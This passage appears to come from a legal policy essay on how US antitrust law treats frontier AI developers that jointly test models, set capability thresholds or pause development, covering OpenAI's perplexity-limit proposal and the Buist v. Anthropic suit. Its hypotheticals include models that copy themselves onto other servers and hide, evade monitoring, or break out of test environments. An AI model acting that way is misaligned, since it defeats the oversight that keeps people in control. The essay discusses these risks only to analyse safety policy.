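These exclusions follow from Congress's goal of having companies combine their efforts to produce more knowledge and better products. An agreement to produce less works against that goal. Excluded conduct is not automatically illegal, but ordinary antitrust law applies to it.

The Act also protects participants only when they are "making or performing a contract" for the venture. Just Security argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving AI research. That is true when an engineer needs to warn a competitor immediately, but it is less persuasive for planned joint evaluations, which involve weeks of preparation, confidential data and access rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were already negotiating a contract for theirs.

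Congress could therefore fully exempt a narrow list of warnings and give joint evaluations of unreleased models the weaker protection of the 1993 Act. Under that Act, developers would avoid treble damages, but a customer could still win a lawsuit by proving that the evaluation had done competition more harm than good.

### What the agencies heard in 2026

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They have since asked the public what should replace them. Just Security lists several commenters who urged the agencies to address AI security:

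- RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, which both study security
- Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, all from free-market organisations
- the Law Reform Institute, which helped shape the Collaboration Act

This is broader support for guidance than one might expect, but it is not necessarily support for an exemption.

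Proposals differ on what conduct the rules should cover. The Law Reform Institute's draft bill of May 2025, which Felstead quotes, would have exempted any exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose was to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. Read literally, this covers a launch date as easily as a jailbreak. Felstead's own list of useful collaborations is more specific:

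- joint safety testing
- reports of incidents and near misses
- exchanges of safety methods and test measures
- shared computing power for safety work
- jointly built models for use in safety tests
- open technical standards
- pauses when a model crosses a safety threshold

Most information exchanges and joint evaluations add to what the participants know or can do, whereas an agreement to pause development limits what they make. Jointly built models are a borderline case, because a model built to test safety might also become a product. An exemption could allow the testing without allowing the participants to sell the model together.

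Simply restoring the old guidelines would not help much. They offered a "safety zone" to competitors with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another to research ventures with at least three independent rivals. Felstead thinks these safety zones would probably not help frontier developers, because the companies that most need to cooperate are too large and too few. New rules would have to depend more on what the companies exchange.

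### Keeping test results away from business decisions

An independent evaluator can test several companies' unreleased models without showing any company the others' results. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each give a model to the same laboratory. The laboratory sends each model's detailed scores only to its owner, but warns all three companies if it finds a new way to make a nerve agent, so they learn what to look for without learning whose model is best at programming.

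*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and that there are questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer might be tempted to judge it leniently or tell it about a competitor's progress. Using a consultant did not protect the oil companies in *Todd* from a lawsuit, so an exemption should both require an outside evaluator and limit what it may pass on.

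When a rival needs to see the details, a restricted team can receive them. Companies planning a merger often use such teams to study each other's confidential data before the deal closes. An AI developer could bar anyone who sees a competitor's results from setting prices, choosing launch dates or working on competing products for six months. The team could tell executives to run a certain test before release, but not which competitor's model prompted the advice. Start-ups would find it hardest to separate these roles, because the person who understands the danger may also decide what to sell.

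Developers can also delay or pool results. The agencies had a safety zone for surveys of health care prices and pay for many years before withdrawing it in 2023. An outside party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than 25% of it.

Those numbers would be a reasonable starting point for statistics about AI incidents or safety spending, but pooling can easily fail to hide each developer's figures in a small industry. If two developers report an average of 40 incidents and one knows that it had 30, it also knows that the other had 50. If there were three developers and the average were about 43, it could work out only that the other two averaged 50, which is still informative. Pooling and delay also make urgent warnings useless. A developer can't fix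 a jailbreak using an average, and thousands of people may have used the jailbreak by the end of a three-month delay.

Even a well-protected exchange could become part of a larger conspiracy, so an exemption should leave courts free to use the exchange as evidence. If two developers compare test results on Monday and both cancel a planned price cut on Tuesday, customers who sue over the prices should be able to tell the jury about the comparison, even if the comparison itself was legal.

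## When does a common capability threshold become a limit on output?

Developers who test for the same danger in the same way can also agree on what each will do when a model reaches a certain score. Such an agreement limits output if it stops companies from building or releasing better models. This can happen even if the agreement only requires safeguards, because all the companies must stop if none of them knows how to build a required safeguard.

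### Measurements, floors and ceilings

A shared measurement commits companies only to a way of testing. For example, developers might agree to measure biological danger with a method the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model's help. If 10% of the novices succeed alone and 35% succeed with the model, its developer is still free to release it. Publishing the scores may even increase competition.

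A shared floor is a minimum level of care. The developers might agree that any model that raises the novices' success rate by more than 20 percentage points must have working filters before release. They can then no longer sell an unfiltered version of such a model, and all may raise prices to pay for the filters. But they still compete to build the best model, and whoever gets the filters working soonest can release first. Felstead favours open technical standards partly because they raise the minimum level of safety across the industry.

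Under a shared ceiling, companies agree not to build or release any model above a set capability level, whatever its safeguards. They stop competing on how capable their best model is, which is much of what AI companies compete on. They may sell as many subscriptions as before, but the agreement still restricts output because customers get a worse model than they would have under competition.

A minimum safety standard can limit output for years. If an agreement requires filters that stop 99.99% of dangerous requests before a company can release a model, and nobody can build such a filter, the agreement holds back every company. The best way to tell whether a threshold is a minimum standard or a limit on output is to ask whether one company can meet it by its own efforts. Companies would compete to build the filter if OpenAI could release its model the day after inventing it, but OpenAI would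 have much less reason to invent it if it had to wait until Google and Anthropic had one too. Cost matters as well, because a $200 million testing programme would hardly affect Google but could keep a start-up out of the market.

Whether a common capability threshold limits output can depend on how it is enforced. A company that ignores a voluntary standard may only be embarrassed, but a $500 million penalty would assure each member that the others will comply. That assurance makes a safety agreement work, and would do the same for a cartel. Enforcement against outsiders is a greater danger to competition. If the largest customers agree to buy only from certified developers, even a test intended just to measure capability can shut a company out, and whoever runs it helps decide who may compete.

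OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared safety standards to building codes and fire standards. The comparison fits minimum safety requirements better than limits on capability, since fire codes mostly specify how to make a tower safe. Such codes can also raise antitrust problems, as one of the main antitrust cases about private standards involved the association that writes America's leading fire and electrical codes.

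### Heaters, boilers and plastic pipes

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, tested products in its laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. It twice refused to approve the burner. The manufacturer alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests weren't objective, and that the utilities wouldn't supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because people won't buy a gas burner, however good, if they can't get gas for it. The Court treated the alleged refusal to supply gas as a group boycott and did not decide whether the burner was safe.

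*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. Hydrolevel had developed a version with a time delay. An executive of the dominant manufacturer, who sat on the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code, helped draft a question to the society about time delays. The subcommittee's chairman prepared a reply suggesting that such delays were unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to police themselves.

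In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether its electrical code should permit plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wires inside a building. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The producers argued that the vote was protected political lobbying because many governments adopt the code as law. The Supreme Court disagreed, at least for harm caused by the private standard itself. It said that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Courts tolerate such agreements because good standards can help customers, provided that the standards are based on expert judgment and fair procedures keep interested companies from controlling the result.

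These decisions would help a start-up whose model failed a biased test. They would help customers less if every leading developer willingly accepted the same capability limit, because there would be no excluded rival to complain.

### The 2004 Act

Congress encouraged fair procedures in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which gives standards bodies much the same protection from the per se rule and treble damages that joint research ventures get. To qualify, a body's procedures must provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals, and consensus.

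Like the law on joint research, the Act does not protect market division or needless exchanges of commercial information, such as costs and prices. It also excludes agreements to set or restrain prices. It has no separate exclusion for output restrictions, but a court could well decide that a ceiling on product quality restrains prices.

Frontier developers would get little from this law because it protects the standards body but not the companies that take part in it. OpenAI and Google could still owe treble damages for a threshold they had helped to write. A committee of three frontier developers would also fail the law's balance requirement, because a qualifying body would need to give real influence to others, such as business customers, start-ups, developers of open-weight models and specialists in biological security. Such a body would probably work slowly, since consensus and appeals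 take time, and a threshold could be out of date before members agreed on it.

### How much room should a hen have?

The closest precedent for a disputed AI threshold is probably a standard for chicken cages. Around 2000, a typical caged hen in the United States had about 48 square inches of space, roughly half a sheet of office paper. United Egg Producers, an industry cooperative, adopted guidelines that would gradually raise this to 67 square inches for most hens. A farm that kept the same cages would have to hold about 28% fewer hens. To sell eggs as certified, a producer had to follow the guidelines for all its hens, including those whose eggs it sold without the label. The programme also restricted refilling cages when hens died.

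Egg buyers sued, claiming that the industry had used an animal welfare standard to cut supply and raise prices. They said the standard was part of a scheme that also included slaughtering hens early and exporting eggs at a loss. The producers replied that scientists had recommended more space, that retailers and the public wanted better treatment for hens, and that any farmer could build another henhouse.

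| Trial | Buyers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 2018 | A class of direct purchasers | The jury found a conspiracy to reduce supply, but not an unreasonable restraint of trade |
| Philadelphia, 2019 | Supermarket chains and other retailers | The jury found for the producers |
| Chicago, 2023 | Kraft, General Mills, Kellogg and Nestlé | The jury found for the buyers and awarded about $17.7 million, or about $53 million after trebling |

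The buyers in the 2018 trial appealed, arguing that the court should have applied the per se rule. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict and the use of the rule of reason, because the certification programme was not on its face an agreement to reduce the supply of eggs. The 2023 defendants, who included the egg companies Cal-Maine and Rose Acre, contested the verdict against them after the trial. Even if that verdict stands, a jury's finding about eggs doesn't bind a court judging another industry.

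Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure why they disagreed. The difference between the buyers may have mattered. The supermarkets' own trade association had backed animal-welfare guidelines, which made it easier to argue that retailers had got what they asked for. Kraft and the other food manufacturers used eggs as an ingredient and could more easily present themselves as buyers who had simply overpaid. The lawyers and witnesses also differed, and the rule of reason leaves jurors a lot of room to weigh the same facts differently.

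The hens did need more space, but the standard could also reduce their number. An AI capability threshold could likewise meet a real safety need while reducing output. Developers would also need to explain any rule that went beyond its apparent purpose, as the buyers said the whole-flock rule did. For example, a threshold might cover models that a developer uses only inside the company. That could be sensible, since an internal model can escape or attack other systems, but it would also slow the research behind the next product.

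### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring the progress of AI models by their perplexity. To calculate it, a developer runs a model on text it was not trained on and records the probability the model assigned to each next token (a word or piece of a word). If the typical probability is one in four, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

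In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted developers to use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI also unilaterally published its own scores, although Pachocki conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A private exchange of scores would be riskier, because loss can help forecast a model's strength before its training is finished.

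Pachocki then went beyond measurement and proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" had reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone was a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also predicted "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

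On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said that passing each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

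The limits on superintelligence are caps, while the requirement to demonstrate safeguards is a minimum standard. Pachocki's common limits are written as a minimum standard, but they would act as a cap until somebody reached the milestone. The word "our" is a problem because, if it refers to the whole industry, a company that built a better monitor could not use it to get ahead and might have to share it first.

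Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed the principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, presumably because the limits can always move. Movable limits are worse for competition in one respect, because rivals have to meet repeatedly to decide how much better their products may become, whereas they may never need to discuss a fixed limit again.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI did not say where the plan's first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did say that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and that it had paused some of its own work in September "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage by holding back every company that agreed to it. Customers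 who sued could quote Altman and Brockman's own post, which says competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

It is also unclear whether OpenAI wants an agreement in the legal sense. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says companies could adopt the proposal "individually". Pachocki wrote of an "industry standard" and of developers acting "jointly". According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman hoped the field could agree to common limits and pointed out that the companies had already promised under the White House Accords to establish safety standards, but those accords are not an antitrust exemption. If each company adopted the same limit because it expected the others to do so, a court could still find an agreement, as in *Interstate Circuit*.

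### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most basic drawback is that loss describes only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model to write code or solve scientific problems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives examples using Anthropic's internal score for overall ability:

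| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss might have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing most of the improvement that customers noticed in those years.

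Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker. They could also gain an advantage by accident. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose one model gives a word a one in 16 chance, while a second splits the word in two and gives each half a one in four chance. Both models predict the word equally well, but the perplexity per token is 16 for the first and 4 for the second.

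The choice of measure could decide which company has to stop first. Anthropic has good technical reasons to object to raw perplexity, but it also has a commercial one, because a limit per token would tend to stop its models sooner. OpenAI has an equally obvious interest in the choice. The steel producers in *Allied Tube* had to recruit 230 voters to get the standard they wanted, whereas three or four AI developers could agree on a favourable measure in a meeting.

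Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching a model unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A limit on perplexity would probably slow progress without stopping it, because models can improve in other ways. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity became more capable at about half the rate of the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Customers would lose less than under a complete halt, but the public would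 also get less protection.

### Do the Collaboration Act's words reach these agreements?

The U.S. Senate bill's information track, which extends to testing, could cover work on a common measurement, although the bill doesn't mention standards, thresholds or perplexity. OpenAI would still need to connect perplexity to one of the six risks. For loss of oversight, it could argue that models with lower perplexity are harder to monitor.

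The delay track's phrase "delaying or otherwise limiting" covers both a cap on development and a rule against releasing a model without filters, so the bill protects caps and minimum safety standards equally. Oddly, it may give less protection to some of the mildest standards. An agreement that each company will hire an outside evaluator, or use 10% of its computing power for safety research, neither exchanges information nor clearly limits AI. Such an agreement would often survive a challenge under ordinary antitrust law, but the companies could not be sure that the exemption covered it.

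According to Constantin, the first threshold that Altman and Brockman want would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so it fits the exemption fairly well. Their broader ceiling fits less well. They want to protect "individual agency" and "freedom", and they leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Those aims go beyond the six covered risks, so the agreement might fail the exclusive-purpose condition. The companies would probably also have to notify the Justice Department again whenever they changed the limit's scope.

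Kaplan, the chief science officer of a leading developer, argued in the reply that a limit based only on perplexity could push research in a more dangerous direction. That argument could help the Attorney General block such a limit as likely to increase covered risks overall. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two measures correspond closely to the bill's risks of lost oversight and self-improvement, so companies could more easily defend a threshold based on them.

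Congress could write the difference between floors and ceilings into the delay track. It could require companies to specify what evidence would satisfy an exempt threshold, let an independent evaluator judge that evidence, and allow any company that passes to proceed immediately without its rivals' consent. Companies that wanted to hold back a model regardless of its safeguards would then have to justify a pause.

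## Can a statute protect delays and pauses without protecting cartels?

A statute can protect many useful pauses without protecting cartels if it requires developers to state in advance which danger they are responding to, which models they will hold back, how long they will wait, and what would let them resume sooner. The Collaboration Act clearly requires only a statement of the danger and the scope of the restriction, so it could protect a delay that lasts much longer than the danger justifies.

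### How a coordinated pause would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed plan for an AI pause, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. Under their plan, a pause begins when a model fails a test. Felstead summarises it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses the development and release of similar models and doesn't publish related research.
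3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and add safeguards.
5. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose Google finds that its newest model can copy itself onto another company's servers and hide there. If only Google had to stop, it would lose ground because it had tested carefully, and its rivals would learn to test less thoroughly. Under the third step, OpenAI and Anthropic would also stop work on similar models. But a developer far behind might welcome this rule, because it would lose little if its own model failed, and the failure could stop the leader. The plan therefore depends heavily on who runs the tests and which models count as similar.

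Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which differ in how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Version | What each developer commits to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, although the public may press it to pause | Little |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with a shared auditor, promising to pause if any participant's model fails | Significant, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
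| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers to hire outside testers, report failures and pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Pausing requirement | Obeying a law | None |

The more firmly developers commit to a pause, the more likely it is to work, but their antitrust risk usually rises too. Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that no developer paused after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter because none could be confident that the others would follow. Developers could reassure each other with firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff could use the documents recording those terms to prove that an agreement existed and what it said.

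A shared auditor only partly solves this problem. Each developer would sign only with the auditor, but would know that its rivals had signed the same contract, as the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* knew that they had all received the same letter. Felstead thinks a court might apply the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and used objective tests, by analogy with industries where rivals must coordinate for the product to exist. A football league, for example, needs common rules before anybody can play. The analogy is fairly weak, because AI companies can make models without pausing together.

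Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law ordering developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. An exemption is a compromise, since it lets companies make firm promises without requiring them to.

### Carmakers that slowed down together

Competitors have used joint work on a public danger to slow technology. In the 1950s scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars, and the American carmakers agreed to work on the problem together. From 1955 they shared patents on pollution controls royalty-free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that the cooperation had become a conspiracy not to compete.

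According to the department, the companies had agreed to install new pollution controls only on dates they chose together. In 1961 they allegedly delayed installing a device that recycles engine fumes, which they could have fitted nationwide a year earlier. In 1964 they allegedly tried to keep exhaust controls off Californian cars until the 1967 models. That plan failed when California made exhaust controls compulsory by approving devices from four outside manufacturers. The carmakers then found that they could equip their 1966 models.

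The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They promised to license their existing pollution-control patents without royalties and not to agree to delay pollution controls.

The European Commission's diesel case ended with admissions from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. The companies held regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014. Their diesel cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger tank can use more AdBlue before the driver needs a refill. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill distances and exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use, so each knew that the others would not try to win customers with a much cleaner car.

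In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing to do so. It treated this limit on technical development as a restriction "by object", the European category for agreements so harmful that regulators need not prove their effects. It had never before based a cartel finding on technical development alone, and it cut the fines by 20% partly for that reason. It did not object to the companies' work on a common AdBlue filler neck, quality standards for the fluid or a shared software platform for dosing it.

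The two cases show how an agreement can remove a company's reason to solve a safety problem. BMW gained little by designing a larger tank once it had agreed not to use one. The cases do not show that an AI pause would be a sham, because the carmakers delayed a technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be delaying one that may endanger it.

A statute should forbid any pause that holds back safety work. The U.S. Senate bill lets developers limit "testing, or evaluation", and they might try to use that permission to skip an expensive test that none of them wanted to run. They would have to prove that skipping it was meant to reduce a covered risk, which would usually be difficult.

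The diesel case also shows that an exemption from Congress would not fully protect American developers. They sell their models in Europe, where the European Commission could still treat a joint pause as a cartel.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September over an alleged slowdown pact, giving a court the chance to consider some of these problems. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

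The plaintiffs say the companies mostly made their agreement on one day, 12 September. Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. Stan reports that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

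The plaintiffs also use the companies' comments about antitrust law against them. Amodei had said that some safety conversations would need a waiver, Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane had confirmed that talks were already under way. According to Stan, the complaint treats the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead as proof of intent. The first inference is weak because a careful company may ask for permission when the law is unclear. If courts treated such requests as confessions, companies would stop making them. The second inference depends on whether Lehane's talks were about the pace of development or something milder, such as sharing test methods.

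A public "I agree" may also express only a shared opinion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territory. One company's chief executive had said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might make a quick profit but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the companies' behaviour was just as consistent with each acting alone. But in 2016 a federal judge, relying partly on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline", let travellers pursue a claim that four airlines had agreed to limit the growth of flights.

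In their statements, the AI executives responded to each other more directly than the telephone companies did, which helps the plaintiffs. But an agreement to "pace the frontier" doesn't specify which models the companies would delay or for how long. A pausing agreement like the one Alaga and Schuett describe would specify both, so customers who challenged it would have a much better case than the plaintiffs in *Buist*.

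The plaintiffs say the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, because models would improve more slowly than under competition. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They sued only six days after the alleged agreement. A subscriber paying $20 a month would have paid about $4 for that period, so it would be hard to show that anyone had lost much yet. But liability could grow quickly. If ten million subscribers each lost $5 of value, they would lose $50 million in total, or $150 million after trebling.

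The plaintiffs object mainly to companies deciding the matter among themselves. They do not oppose the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law generally protects such requests. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

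ABC News reported that none of the companies immediately responded to a request for comment. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. The defendants will probably ask it to dismiss the case, arguing that their executives expressed similar opinions without promising each other anything.

### What the missing exclusion might permit

The sponsors may have had a good reason to apply the Collaboration Act's exclusion of price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts only to the information track. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies bought surplus petrol to keep it from pushing down the market price. The Supreme Court called this price-fixing even though the companies hadn't agreed on a particular price. Holding back AI models can raise prices in the same way, so a ban on price-fixing in the delay track might have let plaintiffs attack every delay the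 sponsors wanted to protect.

The gap could still be dangerous because companies can limit a model's use without delaying it. Suppose three developers agree to charge at least $2,000 a month for a model that finds software flaws, so that fewer criminals can afford it. This price floor would also limit the model's use, and the U.S. Senate text allows agreements that reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" use. The companies would have to prove that reducing the risk was their exclusive purpose. They would probably fail, since the floor would also bring in extra money from every honest customer.

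An agreement to divide up customers would be harder to judge. OpenAI might supply the flaw-finding model only to banks, Google only to hospitals and Anthropic only to power companies. Each developer could get to know its own industry well enough to spot an impostor. The arrangement does limit deployment, and the safety reason is plausible, but every hospital would have to accept Google's price. A court might find that the companies could check identities without dividing up the customers, and infer that they also wanted to avoid competing. But if it believed their stated motives, the bill might protect the arrangement.

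The exclusive-purpose condition works least well against a sincere boycott. Suppose the three developers pause, a start-up refuses to join them, and they agree to cut off its access to their existing models, which its programmers use every day. Their motive might be entirely about safety, since they may believe that the pause will fail if the start-up carries on. The bill allows agreements to limit the development of "artificial intelligence" without saying that it must be the participants' own, so the developers could claim the exemption for forcing a competitor to stop. The start-up would lose its business because it had declined to join a private agreement.

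Congress could exclude cartel conduct from the delay track without excluding every delay. It could forbid participants to agree on prices, divide up customers or punish companies that stay out, and state that a delay is not price-fixing merely because it may affect prices. Developers would still need an exception for refusing dangerous customers, such as those they reasonably suspect of trying to build a weapon.

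### Felstead's output-limit amendment

Felstead suggests protecting pauses through the 1993 joint-research law, which currently excludes them. Congress would let participants restrict output if they could show that the restriction was linked to reducing a risk and had been agreed through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". Participants could pause in response to a newly discovered vulnerability or an unexpected ability, but not because of a general wish to slow down.

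This is stricter than the Collaboration Act, which requires neither a time limit nor openness. The joint-research law gives weaker protection, because participants escape only the per se rule and treble damages. The government also publishes notices under that law, but it would have to keep notices of an AI delay confidential.

The main weakness of Felstead's amendment is that a court would still have to judge the pause under the rule of reason. The joint-research law requires judges to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", but the main benefit of a pause is safety. The companies might therefore avoid automatic condemnation and still lose because they could show no benefit to competition that offset the harm. Congress would have to tell courts to count a reduction in the specified danger as a benefit. It would also have to change the law's separate exclusion for agreements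 that limit participants' other research, at least for pauses that stop training as well as release.

With those changes, the amendment might suit companies that can plan a pause carefully and accept some risk of paying damages. A company that expected a delay to cost customers $4 billion might still refuse to take part, because it could owe $4 billion even without treble damages, compared with $12 billion with them. The Collaboration Act would give that company much more reassurance, but its customers would bear the cost.

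### Ninety days after a failed biology test

Suppose an outside laboratory tests an unreleased model from a developer called Ash. In a simulation, 10% of novices complete the main steps of culturing a dangerous virus without help, but 45% do with the model. Ash warns two competitors, Birch and Cedar, which are finishing similar models. On 1 March the three agree not to release any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

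The agreement ends on 30 May, after 90 days. A developer may release its model sooner if the laboratory finds that the model's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests. Any of the three may leave after giving 14 days' notice. Before the delay begins, they send the Justice Department a description of the danger and the restriction.

The Collaboration Act would probably protect this agreement because help with biological weapons is a covered risk, the companies hold back only the models that pose it, and they give notice in time. The table below changes one term of the agreement at a time.

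| Change to the agreement | Would the bill protect it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | Probably, at least at first | The bill sets no maximum duration |
| All new models covered | Probably not | Holding back harmless models doesn't reduce the danger |
| A price freeze added | Not the freeze, and perhaps not the delay | Freezing prices neither delays nor limits AI |
| No condition for resuming early | Probably | The bill doesn't require one |

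Developers could make an agreement with no end date for safety reasons and then keep it going for other reasons. Suppose all three developers have working filters by July but wait until December because their old models are still profitable. The bill doesn't specify whether they must prove their purpose only on the day they agreed or for as long as they wait. Customers would argue that each extra month is a new action that needs its own safety reason. They might well win, but they would first have to find out that the filters had been ready since July.

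If the agreement covered all new models, it would also stop Birch from releasing a speech translator and Cedar from releasing an image editor, neither of which could help anyone culture a virus. The developers might reply that they cannot know what a new model can do until somebody tests it. This would justify holding back a large general-purpose model for the two weeks a test might take, but not a translator for three months. A court would probably conclude that a substantial part of the agreement served some other purpose.

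If the developers agreed to keep charging $20 a month until the pause ended, Cedar couldn't cut its price to $15 to win customers while it had no new model to offer. The developers could say that they froze prices because they didn't want to profit from the pause. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), however, the Supreme Court held that an agreement among doctors on maximum fees was per se illegal, even though low fees can benefit patients.

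The developers could also lose their protection for the delay because of the freeze. Under the U.S. Senate bill, no more than an insubstantial part of "the relevant action" may serve other purposes. If a court treated the whole agreement as one action, the freeze might make the delay illegal too, but if it treated the delay and the freeze as two actions, the delay would remain exempt. Under the first reading, lawyers would have a strong reason to keep commercial terms out of a pause, but companies could be punished for a badly chosen side promise.

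Removing the condition for resuming early would do the most harm to safety. Under the original agreement, if Birch's filters pass on day 35, its customers get the model 55 days before the agreement ends, and Ash and Cedar have to hurry to catch up. Without the condition, Birch has to wait until day 90 however good its filters are. It may spend those weeks on a better image editor, and on day 91 it can release the dangerous model with no filters. The bill would probably still protect the agreement, because a delay with no other purpose qualifies even if its terms are badly designed.

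### Terms that a statute could require

Congress could fix most of these weaknesses by requiring five terms in any exempt pause. As Felstead notes, Anthropic has already accepted that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", so some of these terms would add little to what a well-designed pause already needs.

The agreement should name the test result or incident that triggers it, and somebody outside the companies should be able to check that trigger. "A model helped 45% of novices culture a virus" would qualify, but "recent progress has been alarming" would not. This requirement would rule out most pauses that companies invent to spend less on research. It would also make pausing harder for dangers that nobody can yet measure well, such as a model that hides its intentions. For those dangers, Congress could accept a documented incident, such as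 an agent breaking out of its test environment.

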